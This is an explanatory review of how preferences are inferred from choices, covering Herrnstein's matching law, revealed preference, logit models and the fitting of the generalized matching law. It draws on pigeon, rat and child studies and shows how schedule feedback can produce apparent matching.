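# Inferring preferences from choice behaviour: what matching-law and revealed-preference models can and cannot show

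## What choice data record and how models turn them into preferences

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it chooses. Psychologists do it with animals that peck keys or press levers, and economists do it with shoppers and commuters. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, which means estimating an agent's reward function from its sequence of actions. In each field, the researcher records choices, fits a mathematical model to them, and often interprets the fitted numbers as facts about the agent, such as how patient it is or how much it dislikes risk. A number interpreted this way is a preference parameter.

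A pigeon that can peck either of two keys might peck the left one 3,000 times in an hour and the right one 1,000 times. These counts don't establish that the pigeon prefers the left key, or that it prefers it three times as much. The left key may deliver three times as much food or need a lighter peck, or the right key may have been out of order for half the hour. The same problem arises when a person opens one news app three times as often as another.

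Inferring preferences from choices requires a record of the choices, knowledge of the available options and their rewards, and an assumption about how preferences produce choices. The assumption is the easiest of these to overlook, but it strongly affects what the choices show about preferences. Suppose a pigeon steadily splits its pecks 75:25 between two keys that stay the same. If pigeons always choose the option they like better, this split is hard to explain, because all the pecks should go to one key. If they choose the option they like better with some random error, the split measures how much more they like it. If they distribute their pecks in proportion to the rewards from each key, the split reflects those rewards and may carry no information about a liking for one key over the other.

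### Schedules, and an experiment with three pigeons

Animal researchers know what each option delivered because they program it. A reinforcer is an outcome, such as food or money, that follows a response and makes the response more frequent. A schedule is the rule that determines which responses produce a reinforcer.

On an interval schedule, the first response after some time has passed produces a reward. On a variable-interval (VI) schedule of 30 seconds, the waiting time varies around an average of 30 seconds. *Choice & the Matching Law*, a chapter in the textbook Psychology of Learning, explains that the interval sets a maximum rate of reward, which faster pecking cannot raise. On a ratio schedule, the reward comes after a number of responses, so twice as much pecking produces twice as much food. That number is always five on a fixed-ratio 5 schedule and varies on a variable-ratio (VR)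 schedule.

The same split of pecks can mean different things under the two rules, so an observer who saw only the pecks could not tell whether visits to the less generous key were wasteful or sensible. Suppose the left key gives food on average every tenth peck and the right key every thirtieth. A pigeon that pecks 750 times on the left and 250 times on the right gets about 83 portions of food, but it would have got 100 by staying on the left. Its visits to the right key look like a mistake or a preference for something other than food. Now suppose both keys are on interval schedules, with food due every 1.8 minutes on the left and every 9 minutes on the right. In 90 minutes, the left key can yield 50 portions and the right key 10. Food due on the right stays available until the bird pecks for it, so the bird can collect it with occasional pecks while losing little food on the left. A pigeon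 that never tries the right key misses those ten portions.

Those last numbers come from an experiment Herrnstein reported in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961). He kept three pigeons at 80% of their free-feeding weight so that they would work for grain. Each bird faced a red key on the left and a white key on the right. Each key ran on its own VI schedule, and food on one key had no effect on the other's timer.

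Herrnstein varied the two schedules in a way that kept the total constant. If x and y are the average intervals on the two keys in minutes, he chose pairs for which 1/x + 1/y = 1/1.5, so that one portion fell due every 1.5 minutes overall, however the keys divided it. That gave four pairs:

| Average intervals (minutes) | Food due per hour on each key | Share due on the richer key |
|---|---|---|
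| 3 and 3 | 20 and 20 | 50% |
| 2.25 and 4.5 | 26.7 and 13.3 | 67% |
| 1.8 and 9 | 33.3 and 6.7 | 83% |
| 1.5 and no food | 40 and 0 | 100% |

For most of the experiment, Herrnstein added a changeover delay, so that no peck could produce food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. Without the delay, a pigeon that switches keys sometimes gets food on its first peck afterwards, and that food reinforces the switching. Sessions ended after 60 portions of food, which took about 90 minutes, and a bird stayed on one arrangement for between 16 and 45 sessions. He then pooled the last five sessions and calculated, for each bird, the share of its pecks that went to the left key and the share of its food that came from that key.

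The two shares were nearly equal. The largest gap was about 8%, and the gaps followed no regular pattern. This equality is the strict matching law:

B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

Here B1 and B2 count the responses to the two options, and R1 and R2 count the reinforcers obtained from them. In a made-up session from *The Matching Law* (Poling, Edwards and colleagues, 2011), the proportions of responses and reinforcers are equal: 3,200/(3,200 + 800) = 60/(60 + 15) = 0.8. The difference between obtained and programmed reinforcers matters because the value of a VI schedule is only the shortest average wait the schedule allows, so a bird that pecks very slowly will collect fewer reinforcers than the experimenter programmed.

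The result came from only three pigeons, one of which worked only on the two most even pairs of schedules, but it has held up fairly well. Poling and colleagues report that a large number of later studies with two VI schedules fit a looser version, the generalized matching law, whose two extra parameters account for regular departures from strict equality. Many of those studies found such departures, usually with responses split more evenly than the food.

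When Herrnstein removed the changeover delay, two of his birds got about 66% of their food from the left key but gave it 50% and 56% of their pecks. Judged by its pecks, the first bird was indifferent between the keys, although the left one supplied about twice as much food. With the delay in force, the same method would have shown a clear preference. The delay was only 1.5 seconds, which makes it hard to treat the split as a property of the bird.

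Herrnstein explained matching without appealing to preference. He proposed that a pigeon pecks a key at a rate proportional to the rate at which it gets food from that key, p = ke, with the same constant k for both keys. The share of pecks on the first key is then ke1/(ke1 + ke2), which equals that key's share of the food because k cancels. On this account, the bird responds to each key separately, without comparing the two.

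Herrnstein also saw a weakness in his account. Earlier experiments with a single key had not found simple proportionality, because animals pecked too much when food was rare or too little when it was frequent. He suspected that the delay had produced the proportionality in his own data by discouraging short visits to the poor key and prolonging stays at the rich one. His explanation is therefore open to doubt, but it does show that a regular and quite precise relation between choices and payoffs can be explained without assuming that the animal ranks anything.

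### Two other ways to read a choice

Economists start from purchases, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a rule for inferring preferences from them. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state it in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a consumer who chooses bundle x when bundle y was also available, for instance because it cost no more, reveals a preference for x over y. Suppose coffee costs $4 and tea $2, and a shopper buys two coffees and one tea for $10. One coffee and three teas would also have cost $10, so she has revealed a preference for the bundle she bought.

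The rule shows which option the shopper prefers, but not by how much. It also provides a test, because under Samuelson's weak axiom the shopper must not reveal the opposite preference on another day. (Economists now mostly use a related axiom, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference or GARP, which covers longer chains of choices.) What the ranking represents is less settled. According to Hands's history of consumer theory, *The Road to Rationalization*, the approach was originally meant to replace mental states such as utility and preference with consistency of choice. Hands adds that the economists who used the various versions of choice theory never agreed on the theory's empirical content. "Revealed preference" can therefore mean that a choice uncovers something in the consumer's mind, or only that her choices are consistent with each other.

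The pigeon's behaviour is hard to interpret with this approach. Peck by peck, it chose left when right was available and right when left was available, which looks like a contradiction or indifference. If the unit of choice is the whole session, the bird made one choice, to divide its effort 75:25, and there is no contradiction. The researcher has to decide what counts as a choice before applying the rule, because the record of pecks doesn't determine it.

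Random utility models take the split itself as the measurement. In such a model each option i has a utility made of a systematic part v_i and a random term, and the agent chooses whichever option has the highest total. When the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing option i takes the logit form, also known as softmax:

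P(i) = exp(σv_i) / Σ_j exp(σv_j)

The sum runs over all the available options. The scale parameter σ is inversely proportional to the spread of the random terms. As σ grows, the agent almost always chooses the option with the highest v, and as σ approaches zero, all options become equally likely. With two options, a 75% share for the first implies σ(v_1 − v_2) = ln 3, or about 1.1, and a 90% share implies about 2.2. The model therefore turns a choice frequency into a utility difference, which a ranking cannot supply.

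Researchers have disagreed about where the randomness comes from. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for that year's economics prize, contrasts two traditions. Psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce treated an individual's choice as probabilistic in itself. McFadden, who derived the logit model from economic theory, treated each person's choice as deterministic and used the random term to represent what the analyst does not know about people and options. In his account, 75% of a city's commuting trips could be by car because three quarters of commuters always drive and the rest never do. This account suits data on many travellers observed once each better than data on one pigeon that pecks 4,000 times, because the pigeon's own choices vary. Even then, an analyst can attribute the variation to unrecorded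 changes from one peck to the next.

### Describing, predicting and revealing

When a model fits a set of choices well, that is evidence that it describes those choices. People often also infer that the model predicts choices not yet observed and that its parameters are the agent's preferences. Evidence for one of these three claims can be poor evidence for the next.

To say that the matching law describes behaviour is a modest claim. Poling and colleagues cite three studies which found that the generalized matching law describes reasonably well how basketball players divide their shots between two-point and three-point attempts, depending on the points each kind of shot yields. They call this sort of result noteworthy, but they cannot see how a coach would use it to score more.

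They set two conditions for prediction. The researcher must have enough past data to solve the equation and must know that current conditions are equivalent to those under which the data arose. The second condition is demanding. When experimenters replace continuous access to both keys with separate trials of one choice each, animals typically stop dividing their responses and choose only the option that brings food sooner. A matching equation fitted to continuous pecking would not predict this change, however well it fitted the original data.

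Reading the parameters as preferences is a further claim, and it is sometimes reasonable. Poling and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which McAdie and colleagues first had hens peck two keys for food on VI schedules and found matching. They then arranged for pecks on one key to occasionally produce recorded poultry-shed noise, and the hens shifted their pecks away from that key. It seems fair to conclude that hens dislike the noise, because the shift followed the experimenters' introduction of it. A single 75:25 split with nothing to compare it to would not support such a conclusion.

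Good prediction would not show that the bird's choices come from comparing utilities either. If v is the logarithm of the reinforcers obtained from each key and σ equals 1, the logit formula becomes R1/(R1 + R2), which is the strict matching law. Herrnstein's account leads to the same expression without a utility or any comparison by the bird. The two accounts therefore fit every matching session equally well and give the same forecast for the next one.

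A similar problem arises within a single model when different parameter values predict the same choice probabilities, so that no amount of data can distinguish them. A model without this problem is called identifiable. The logit model as written above is not identifiable, because adding the same constant to every v, or doubling every v while halving σ, leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The econometrics course text *Static Discrete Choice Models* makes the same point about shifting and rescaling utilities for any distribution of the random terms. Analysts get round this by convention, usually by setting one option's utility to zero and fixing the scale of the noise. The pigeon's 1.1 is then the difference in utility between the two keys, measured in units of noise. A second pigeon with the same 1.1 might care twice as much about the difference and peck twice as erratically.

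## Fitting the generalized matching law to one subject

A 75:25 split of pecks is a single observation, and the generalized matching law has two unknowns. To estimate both, a researcher has to change the payoffs several times and record how the subject's split moves. Baum (1974), in *On two types of deviation from the matching law*, set out the equation that researchers usually fit to the results:

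log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b

B is the number of responses and R is the number of reinforcers obtained, as before. The parameter a is the subject's sensitivity to the reinforcer ratio, and b is the subject's bias, a preference for one option that stays the same at every reinforcer ratio. Without logarithms the equation is B1/B2 = b(R1/R2)^a, which reduces to strict matching when a and b both equal 1. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, which is easier to fit. The line's slope is a, and its height is log b where the two options yield equal numbers of reinforcers.

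### From schedules to a line

The procedure runs in this order:

1. Choose at least five reinforcer ratios, spread on both sides of 1:1, and program a pair of schedules for each. Two ratios would be enough to draw a line, but any two points lie on some line, so nothing would be left over to check it with. Interval schedules are the usual choice, because ratio schedules tie reinforcers to responses whatever the subject prefers.
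2. Keep the subject on each pair until its choices stop drifting.
3. From the last session or sessions, count the responses to each option (or the time spent on it) and the reinforcers the subject actually obtained.
4. Take the logarithm of the response ratio and of the reinforcer ratio. Each pair of schedules now supplies one point.
5. Fit a straight line through the points by regression.

Stoilova, Wette and Stüttgen (2019), in *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm to Study Neural Mechanisms and Neurochemical Modulation*, fitted the generalized matching law to each of three thirsty rats that poked their noses into two ports for water. Each rat worked on five pairs of schedules for three days per pair, in an order that differed between rats, and the researchers analysed only the third day of each pair. All three rats had slopes below 1 and mild biases.

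Three days is short compared with the 16 to 45 sessions that Herrnstein's pigeons spent on each arrangement. But the rats learned fast enough to follow a 3:1 schedule that Stoilova and colleagues reversed as often as every 20 minutes, although the animals had not fully adjusted by the end of the 20 minutes. If a rat has just come from the opposite ratio, stopping too early will make the fitted line too flat, because the rat is still partly responding to the old ratio and splits its pokes too evenly.

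### A worked example

Suppose a subject produces these five points:

| Reinforcer ratio R1/R2 | log10 | Response ratio B1/B2 | log10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | −0.903 | 0.24 | −0.620 |
| 1/2 | −0.301 | 0.72 | −0.143 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.301 | 2.19 | 0.340 |
| 8 | 0.903 | 6.65 | 0.823 |

The second column is x and the fourth is y. The x values average zero, so the least-squares slope is Σxy/Σx² = 1.448/1.812, or 0.80, and the intercept is the average of the y values, 0.10. So b is 10^0.1, or 1.26.

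A sensitivity of 0.8 means that when the reinforcer ratio doubles, the response ratio grows by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The subject undermatches, meaning that its response ratio changes in the same direction as the reinforcer ratio but by less. A bias of 1.26 means that when both options provide equal reinforcement, the subject makes 126 responses to option 1 for every 100 to option 2, a split of about 56:44.

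Undermatching and bias can offset each other. At a reinforcer ratio of 1:8, strict matching predicts 11% of responses on option 1, but this subject makes 19% there because undermatching and bias both raise that share. At 8:1, undermatching lowers the share while bias raises it, and the subject makes 87% of its responses on option 1 against a predicted 89%. At about 3:1 the two effects cancel, and the response ratio is 3.03. A researcher who ran only that condition would have concluded that the subject matched perfectly and had no bias.

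Many authors use "bias" for log b, which is 0 when there is no bias, while b itself is 1, so published values need some care. Reed and Kaplan (2011), in *Matching Law Tutorial for Practitioners*, give the example of an invented client who can get attention through aggression or an appropriate request. The slope is 0.87 and the bias is −0.009. This bias value is a logarithm, so b is 0.98 and the client has practically no bias toward either response.

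### What moves the slope and the intercept

The bias term b reflects anything that favours one option by a constant factor and is missing from R1/R2. For example, one key may need a harder peck, or the subject may be right-handed or prefer one colour. Reed and Kaplan add the quality of what each option delivers, such as how warmly a caregiver responds.

Undermatching is harder to explain, and Baum called the reasons for it obscure. He noted that subjects tend to come closer to matching under conditions that help them tell the options apart, and suggested that a slope of 1 might be the norm when discrimination is best. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, which analyses data from mice and monkeys, lists three possible causes: the animal fails to detect the better option, credits a reward to the wrong action, or chooses too randomly. None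 of these is a preference in the ordinary sense, so an animal that likes food as much as any other may have a low slope because the two keys look alike.

The logit model reproduced strict matching when σ was 1. If σ can take other values and each option's utility includes a constant for bias, the model gives the generalized matching law exactly, with σ in place of a. An economist could therefore describe a psychologist's reported sensitivity of 0.8 as somewhat noisier choice than under strict matching.

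The number of responses required to switch schedules also affects how closely behaviour follows matching. In one experiment, subjects chose between a VI 2-minute and a VI 6-minute schedule and had to make one, two or four responses to change over. With four, they overmatched in both responses and time. With one, they undermatched in time and gave mixed results in responses. The richer schedule provided reinforcement three times as often throughout, so the experimenters shifted subjects from undermatching to overmatching in time without changing the relative reinforcement rates.

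Undermatching may also come from fitting one line to points that fall on two. In another experiment, animals visited the poorer option more often than matching would predict, and these visits were brief and roughly constant in length. When the experimenters relabelled the options as rich and lean instead of left and right, the slope was about 1, with a bias towards the lean option. On the usual left-right plot, such a subject's points fall on two parallel lines, one for each side of a 1:1 reinforcement ratio, and a single line fitted to all of them has a slope below 1.

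Suppose that, across the five reinforcer ratios of the worked example, the subject has a true slope of 1 but always makes 1.41 times as many responses to the lean option as matching predicts. Its response ratios are then 5.66 at 8:1 and 1.41 at 2:1, with the inverse values at 1:8 and 1:2. A straight line fitted to all five points has a slope of 0.8 and accounts for 98% of the variance. Most researchers would accept that fit and conclude that the subject is insufficiently sensitive to reinforcement, although the better description is that it keeps checking the lean option.

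The pattern in the residuals, the gaps between the points and the fitted line, can reveal the problem when the percentage of variance does not. Sutton, Grace and colleagues (2008) used residuals from 20 studies to compare the generalized matching law with the contingency discriminability model, in which the animal assigns some reinforcers to the wrong option. The discriminability model predicts that the response ratio levels off at extreme reinforcer ratios, because the misassigned reinforcers make the poorer option seem better than it is, whereas the generalized matching law predicts that the line stays straight. Five points from one animal will rarely show this difference, so Sutton and colleagues pooled residuals from hundreds of data points.

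### Bias as a scale of preference

Frequency is only one way in which two options differ. The concatenated matching law adds a term for each of the others:

log(B1/B2) = a_R log(R1/R2) + a_A log(A1/A2) + a_D log(D2/D1) + a_Q log(Q1/Q2) + log b

A is the amount of each reinforcer, D is the delay before it arrives and Q is its quality. The delay ratio is inverted because a shorter delay attracts more responses. *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* contains a more general version. Each activity has a competitive weight, the product of variables such as rate, amount and immediacy, each raised to its own power. An activity's share of the subject's time equals its share of the total weight. With two activities, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights is a sum like the one above.

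The separate slopes describe trade-offs. If a_R is 0.8 and a_A is 0.5, doubling the frequency of food on one key raises the response ratio by a factor of 1.74, and doubling the portion raises it by a factor of 1.41. To cancel the effect of a doubled portion, the experimenter would have to divide the frequency of food on that key by about 1.54. This trade-off is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a preference than a single sensitivity is, because it measures how much of one thing the subject gives up for another.

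Quality has no unit. An experimenter can measure two seconds of access to grain against four, but not the quality of wheat against that of hemp, and so can estimate only the whole term a_Q log(Q1/Q2). If amounts and delays are equal, that term adds to log b, and the regression intercept is their sum. To separate them, the experimenter needs a baseline in which both options deliver the same reinforcer, or has to swap the reinforcers between sides.

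Reed and Kaplan describe classroom experiments that included such a baseline. Neef and colleagues gave students two stacks of maths problems, each reinforced on its own variable-interval schedule. When both stacks earned nickels or both earned the classroom's program money, the students divided their work roughly in proportion to the reinforcement from each stack. When one stack earned nickels and the other program money, all three students worked more for nickels than the reinforcer ratio predicted. Reed and Martens varied effort instead. Students showed little or no bias when the problems were equally difficult, but a substantial bias towards the easier stack when one was harder. Because only one thing changed between the two phases in each experiment, it is fair to read the change in bias as a preference for nickels or for easier work.

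A pigeon experiment published in 1976 used bias to build a scale of value. The birds chose between hemp and buckwheat, then between wheat and buckwheat, and finally between hemp and wheat. The first two conditions gave the values of hemp and wheat in units of buckwheat, and the ratio of those values predicted the bias in the third. For example, using invented figures, if wheat is worth 1.5 buckwheats and hemp is worth 1.2, wheat should draw 1.25 times as many responses as hemp when the two are delivered equally often. The experiment's actual predictions were generally close to what the birds did.

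That is decent evidence, because the prediction could have failed. A pigeon's preference between hemp and wheat might not have matched the one implied by how much it preferred each to buckwheat. The scale does assume that the birds matched their responses to value. When sensitivity is below 1, how much better an option is depends on the measure used. In the worked example, the bias is 1.26 in responses, but option 2 would have to deliver rewards 1.33 times as often as option 1 for the subject to split its responses evenly. A researcher who says "this subject values option 1 a third more" has to specify which measure is meant.

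### Typical slopes

Myers and Myers (1977), in *Undermatching*, examined the existing data on pigeons responding on pairs of VI schedules and fitted lines to the results of four studies. Five of the seven slopes within individual studies were below 1, as were the slopes between studies for both pecks and time.

Baum reached a different conclusion two years later, from 103 sets of data in 23 studies. He found that responses usually undermatched but that time generally matched. Mullins, Agunwamba and Donohoe (1982), in *On the analysis of studies of choice*, re-examined his evidence and found undermatching to be the most common result for both measures. They also objected to his use of R², the share of variance that a fitted line accounts for, to decide whether matching had occurred. R² is a poor test of matching because points that lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.5 have an R² of 1,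 even though that slope is far from matching.

The usual result for animals today is a slope of about 0.8 with an R² of at least 0.9, though individuals vary (Taylor, Tevis and Morris, 2026, *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*). Early laboratory experiments with people gave less regular results, which the equation did not consistently fit well. Later results came closer to the animal pattern when experimenters added signals that ranked the options or made reinforcers more frequent. So a low human slope may partly reflect a person not having worked out which option is reinforced more, which depends on the experiment at least as much as on the person.

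### A slope that depends on how much there is to earn

The standard equation contains only the ratio of reinforcers, so forty portions an hour against ten should produce the same split as four against one. Research on switching between options gives a reason to doubt this.

Avellaneda (2025), in *A model of changeover behavior in two‐alternative choice*, started from the length of visits. On pairs of VI schedules, the time an animal spends at one option before leaving follows an exponential distribution, which means that its chance of leaving in the next second is the same however long it has already stayed. Two leaving rates are then enough to describe the switching. If the animal leaves option 1 at rate λ1 and option 2 at rate λ2, its visits last 1/λ1 and 1/λ2 on average, and the ratio of time spent is

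T1/T2 = λ2/λ1

The matching law constrains the ratio of the times an animal spends at two options, but not the rate at which it leaves each one. An animal that alternates between visits of 20 and 10 seconds has the same time ratio as one that alternates between visits of 4 and 2 seconds, although the second switches five times as often. To get the individual rates, Avellaneda combined the matching law with other theories of how reinforcement drives behaviour. The resulting equations fitted a large published data set very well and outperformed competing models in most cases.

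Some limitations remained, apparently because behaviour changed over the course of long experiments. *Further assessment of a model of changeover behavior* (Avellaneda, 2025) therefore gave rats a new combination of overall and relative reinforcement rates at the start of each session, drawn from a set of 35, with no signal to identify it. The model described the results satisfactorily once sensitivity could vary with the overall rate of reinforcement. The new parameters presumably reflect how easily the rats can tell the options apart and how easily they can switch between them.

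If this holds up, a slope from a single experiment is specific to the overall rate of food in that experiment. Herrnstein's schedules always made one portion of food due every 1.5 minutes, so a line fitted to his birds would describe their behaviour at that rate and might not describe it at a lower one. The problem is worse in an experiment that changes the ratio and the total together, because the fitted line would mix the two effects.

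### What the analyst decides

The fitted slope can depend on whether choice is measured by responses or by time. The response ratio equals the time ratio multiplied by the ratio of local response rates (responses per minute spent at each option). The two measures give the same slope if a pigeon pecks equally fast on both keys, but responses give a steeper slope if it pecks faster on whichever key is richer. Because the two slopes measure different things, a researcher who reports only one should say which.

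Ordinary regression also assumes that the analyst knows the reinforcer ratio without error. The counts may be exact, but if the animal responds to a long-run rate of food, the count from a few sessions is only a noisy measure of that rate. This noise flattens the fitted line. If the true slope is 1 and the error in the log reinforcer ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 log units, the expected slope falls only to about 0.97 with the ratios in the worked example, which run from 1/8 to 8. With five evenly spaced ratios between 1/2 and 2, it falls to about 0.82, and a subject that matches perfectly looks like a typical undermatcher. The easiest protection is to use extreme ratios. Methods that allow for error in both variables also help, but they require an estimate of the size of each error.

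With only five points, the estimates of a and b are also quite uncertain, even when the line looks convincing. If the points in the worked example scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that response ratios were typically off by a quarter, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.56 to 1.04 for a and from about 0.9 to 1.75 for b. Both intervals include 1, the value expected under strict matching with no bias, so the analyst could not claim to have found undermatching or bias.

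A Bayesian fit makes this uncertainty easier to see. The analyst starts with a distribution of plausible slopes, often based on other subjects, and updates it with the new data to get a new distribution. This helps when data are scarce, but the estimate no longer reflects only this subject's choices. If the slope estimated from other animals is 0.8, the slope estimated from this animal's five data points is 1.0, and the two are equally uncertain, the updated estimate is 0.9, and the shift from 1.0 is due entirely to the other animals.

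If a subject never visits one option in a condition, the response ratio is zero or infinite and has no finite logarithm. Analysts can drop the condition, which discards the strongest preferences in the data, or add a small constant to the counts. They can also model the counts directly with a binomial or similar distribution, which allows zeros, but the model has to account for the dependence between successive pecks.

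### Seven children and a therapist

Taylor and colleagues' study shows how much these decisions can matter. They fitted the equation to single eight-minute sessions with seven children aged three to seven, six of them autistic and one with a developmental delay. A line of tape divided a room in two, with toys on both sides. The therapist changed sides every two minutes and interacted with the child only when both were on the same side. The therapist offered general comments and praise in the baseline sessions, and in the later sessions added activities each child had picked in a preference test, such as tickling, spinning or tossing a ball.

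The researchers took five 90-second stretches from a session, in which the therapist spent 100%, 78%, 56%, 33% and 0% of the time on the starting side. For each stretch, they calculated the log ratio of time spent on the two sides for the child and for the therapist, then regressed the child's log ratio on the therapist's. A child who follows the therapist everywhere has a slope of 1. The therapist's location measures how much company was available, not how much the child obtained, so these slopes are not strictly comparable with the 0.8 found in animal experiments.

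| Child | Slope, last baseline session | Slope, first session with chosen activities | Did more time with the therapist last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.11 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Felicity | 0.08 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Lola | 0.07 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Arthur | 0 | 0.75 | No |
| Axel | 0.03 | 0.69 | No |
| Candace | −0.25 | 0.45 | No |
| Travis | 0.02 | 0.13 | No increase |

The average slope rose from 0.01 to 0.37. Yet the three children with the largest increases soon returned to their earlier behaviour, and the three whose social time stayed up had smaller increases. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that an early change in sensitivity may not reliably predict a lasting one.

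The way the researchers handled zeros may be part of the explanation. They added one second whenever the child or the therapist spent no time on one side during a stretch. Arthur never changed sides in his last baseline session, and his log bias was 2. The logarithm of 90 seconds divided by one second is 1.95, so the added second largely determines that figure. If they had added a tenth of a second instead, the log bias would have been about 3. The same fit has an R² of 0.6, which cannot mean that Arthur's movements followed the therapist, because he did not move between sides.

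The added second also affects the slopes. The therapist stayed on one side throughout two of the five stretches, and those two points are so extreme that they have about 95% of the weight in determining the slope. Arthur's slope of 0.75, which is close to the typical value for animals, comes from a session in which he crossed the room only once, after the therapist's first move.

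## Checking whether the schedule or the subject produced the match

A slope close to 1 can come from the schedules as well as from the subject. The matching law relates a subject's responses to the reinforcers it obtained, which depend partly on those responses. If an animal moves more of its pecks to the left key, it usually gets more of its food there, so the two sides of the equation rise together even if the food doesn't influence where it pecks.

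Prelec and Herrnstein (1978), in *Feedback functions for reinforcement*, concluded that the matching equations contain no true independent variable, meaning no quantity outside the subject's control. A researcher therefore can't predict choice from the matching law and the programmed payoffs alone. The prediction also requires the feedback function, the rule by which the environment turns a pattern of responding into a rate of reinforcement.

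### When every allocation matches

The problem is clearest with ratio schedules. Suppose a rat has two levers, both on VR 20, so each press has a one in twenty chance of producing food. If the rat presses the left lever 900 times and the right lever 100 times, it earns about 45 pellets on the left and 5 on the right. Its presses and its pellets both split 90:10, which is perfect matching. If it presses each lever 500 times, it earns about 25 pellets from each, which is also perfect matching. Apart from chance variation in the pellets, every allocation produces a match, so we can't learn anything about the rat from finding one.

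Now suppose the right lever is on VR 40:

| Presses, left and right | Expected pellets, left and right | Response ratio | Reinforcer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 45 and 2.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 500 and 500 | 25 and 12.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 and 900 | 5 and 22.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The response ratio is always half the reinforcer ratio. As long as the rat's allocation varies, for whatever reason, the fitted line has a slope of 1 and b is 0.5, the ratio of the two programmed schedule values, 20/40. An analyst who followed the usual conventions would nevertheless report ideal sensitivity and a two-to-one bias towards the right lever, which yields half as many reinforcers per response.

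When the ratios are unequal, strict matching holds only if the subject puts all its responses on one option, whichever option that is. Herrnstein and Loveland (1975) found in *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules* that pigeons usually, though not always, choose the smaller ratio. This preference is evidence about the birds, because a pigeon that always pecked the key with the larger ratio would have matched equally well.

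### How far interval schedules force the result

On an interval schedule, extra responses bring little extra food, so there is less feedback. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, used one formula for both kinds of schedule:

R = B/(VB + n)

B is the rate of responding on one option, and R is the rate of reinforcers obtained from it. V is the average programmed wait, and n is the number of responses each reinforcer requires beyond those made during the wait. On a ratio schedule, V is zero and n is the ratio. On an interval schedule, n is about 1 if the animal responds at random moments. It is larger if the animal leaves the option for long spells, because available food then stays uncollected until the animal returns, and Prelec put the realistic range at 1 to 30 responses.

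Suppose a pigeon makes 100 pecks a minute and an experimenter somehow dictates what share of them goes to the left key. With n set at 10 for the interval keys, the formula gives these shares of food from the left key:

| Share of pecks on the left | Both keys VR 20 | Left VI 1 minute, right VR 50 | Both keys VI 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 29% | 43% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
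| 80% | 80% | 69% | 57% |

When both keys deliver food on variable-interval (VI) schedules, the share of food from each key depends little on how the subject divides its pecks. If a subject always split its pecks evenly, plotting its share of pecks against its share of food across a series of VI pairs would give a slope of 0. Feedback from the schedule therefore cannot explain why Herrnstein's three pigeons matched in 1961.

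The mixed pair is a bigger problem because the shares of food stay within about 11 percentage points of the shares of pecks, even though the pigeon in this example doesn't choose how to divide its pecks. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those four points accounts for 99% of the variance and has a slope of about 1.6. The schedules alone therefore guarantee an excellent fit here, but not a slope of 1.

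Two interval schedules can also produce automatic matching if the subject responds very slowly. When VB is small compared with n, the formula reduces to R = B/n, which describes a ratio schedule. A subject that rarely visits either option finds a reward waiting almost every time, so it gets about as many rewards from each option as it makes visits.

### Matching at preferences the experimenters imposed

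In 1979, Herrnstein and Heyman reported that pigeons matched on a variable-interval schedule paired with a variable-ratio schedule. Ziriax and Silberberg (1984), in *Concurrent Variable-Interval Variable-Ratio Schedules Can Provide Only Weak Evidence for Matching*, suspected that the schedules had produced this result. They simulated different response ratios on a computer and recorded the reinforcers each ratio earned. Matching appeared over a wide range of ratios they chose. It also appeared at arbitrary ratios when they calculated the reinforcers from the schedules' feedback functions instead of simulating them.

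Ziriax and Silberberg then tried the same thing with three live pigeons. In some conditions they changed how long the birds could eat at each reinforcer, which shifted the birds' preference towards one key or the other. The ratio of reinforcer frequencies generally shifted with the birds' choices, so matching held at the new preferences too. They concluded that on these schedules the reinforcer frequencies follow choice, rather than the other way round.

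*Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules*, a thesis on the same work, makes a stronger claim. It reports matching at all the preferences selected and describes it as seemingly "procedurally dictated". The journal article's "generally" is safer, because the formula above produces exact matching at only one allocation (40% in the example) and approximate matching near it.

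The criticism applies to what Herrnstein and Heyman could infer from the match, but it does not explain why their birds settled on the allocations they did. If many allocations look like matching, the one a bird chooses is still a fact about that bird, and it may be more useful than the slope.

### Forecasting choice from programmed payoffs

Adding a feedback function to the matching law yields predictions, and Prelec and Herrnstein tested a surprising one. They gave four hungry pigeons three keys, with the left key on a VR schedule and the centre and right keys on equal but independent VI schedules. They occasionally covered the centre key.

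Matching requires every key to pay the same amount per peck. On a VR key that amount is fixed at 1/C, where C is the ratio. Setting the interval key's return, 1/(VB + n), equal to 1/C gives

B = (C − n)/V

This expression has no term for the other interval key. If the centre key is removed, pecking on the right key should therefore stay the same, and all the pecks that had gone to the centre key should go to the ratio key on the left.

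That is roughly what happened. On average the birds gave up 48 pecks a minute on the centre key, added 40 on the left and added only 7 on the right. Prelec and Herrnstein attributed the small rise on the right to fewer interruptions there, which would lower n. The formula is less successful at predicting the actual rates. For the two birds on VI 60 seconds and VR 50, it gives just under 50 pecks a minute on an interval key, and they made between 37 and 51. For the other two, on VI 50 seconds and VR 67, it gives up to 79, and they made between 39 and 55. The formula fits those two birds only if n is somewhere between 21 and 35, so the fit depends heavily on a free parameter. The prediction about where the freed pecks go does not depend on n in this way.

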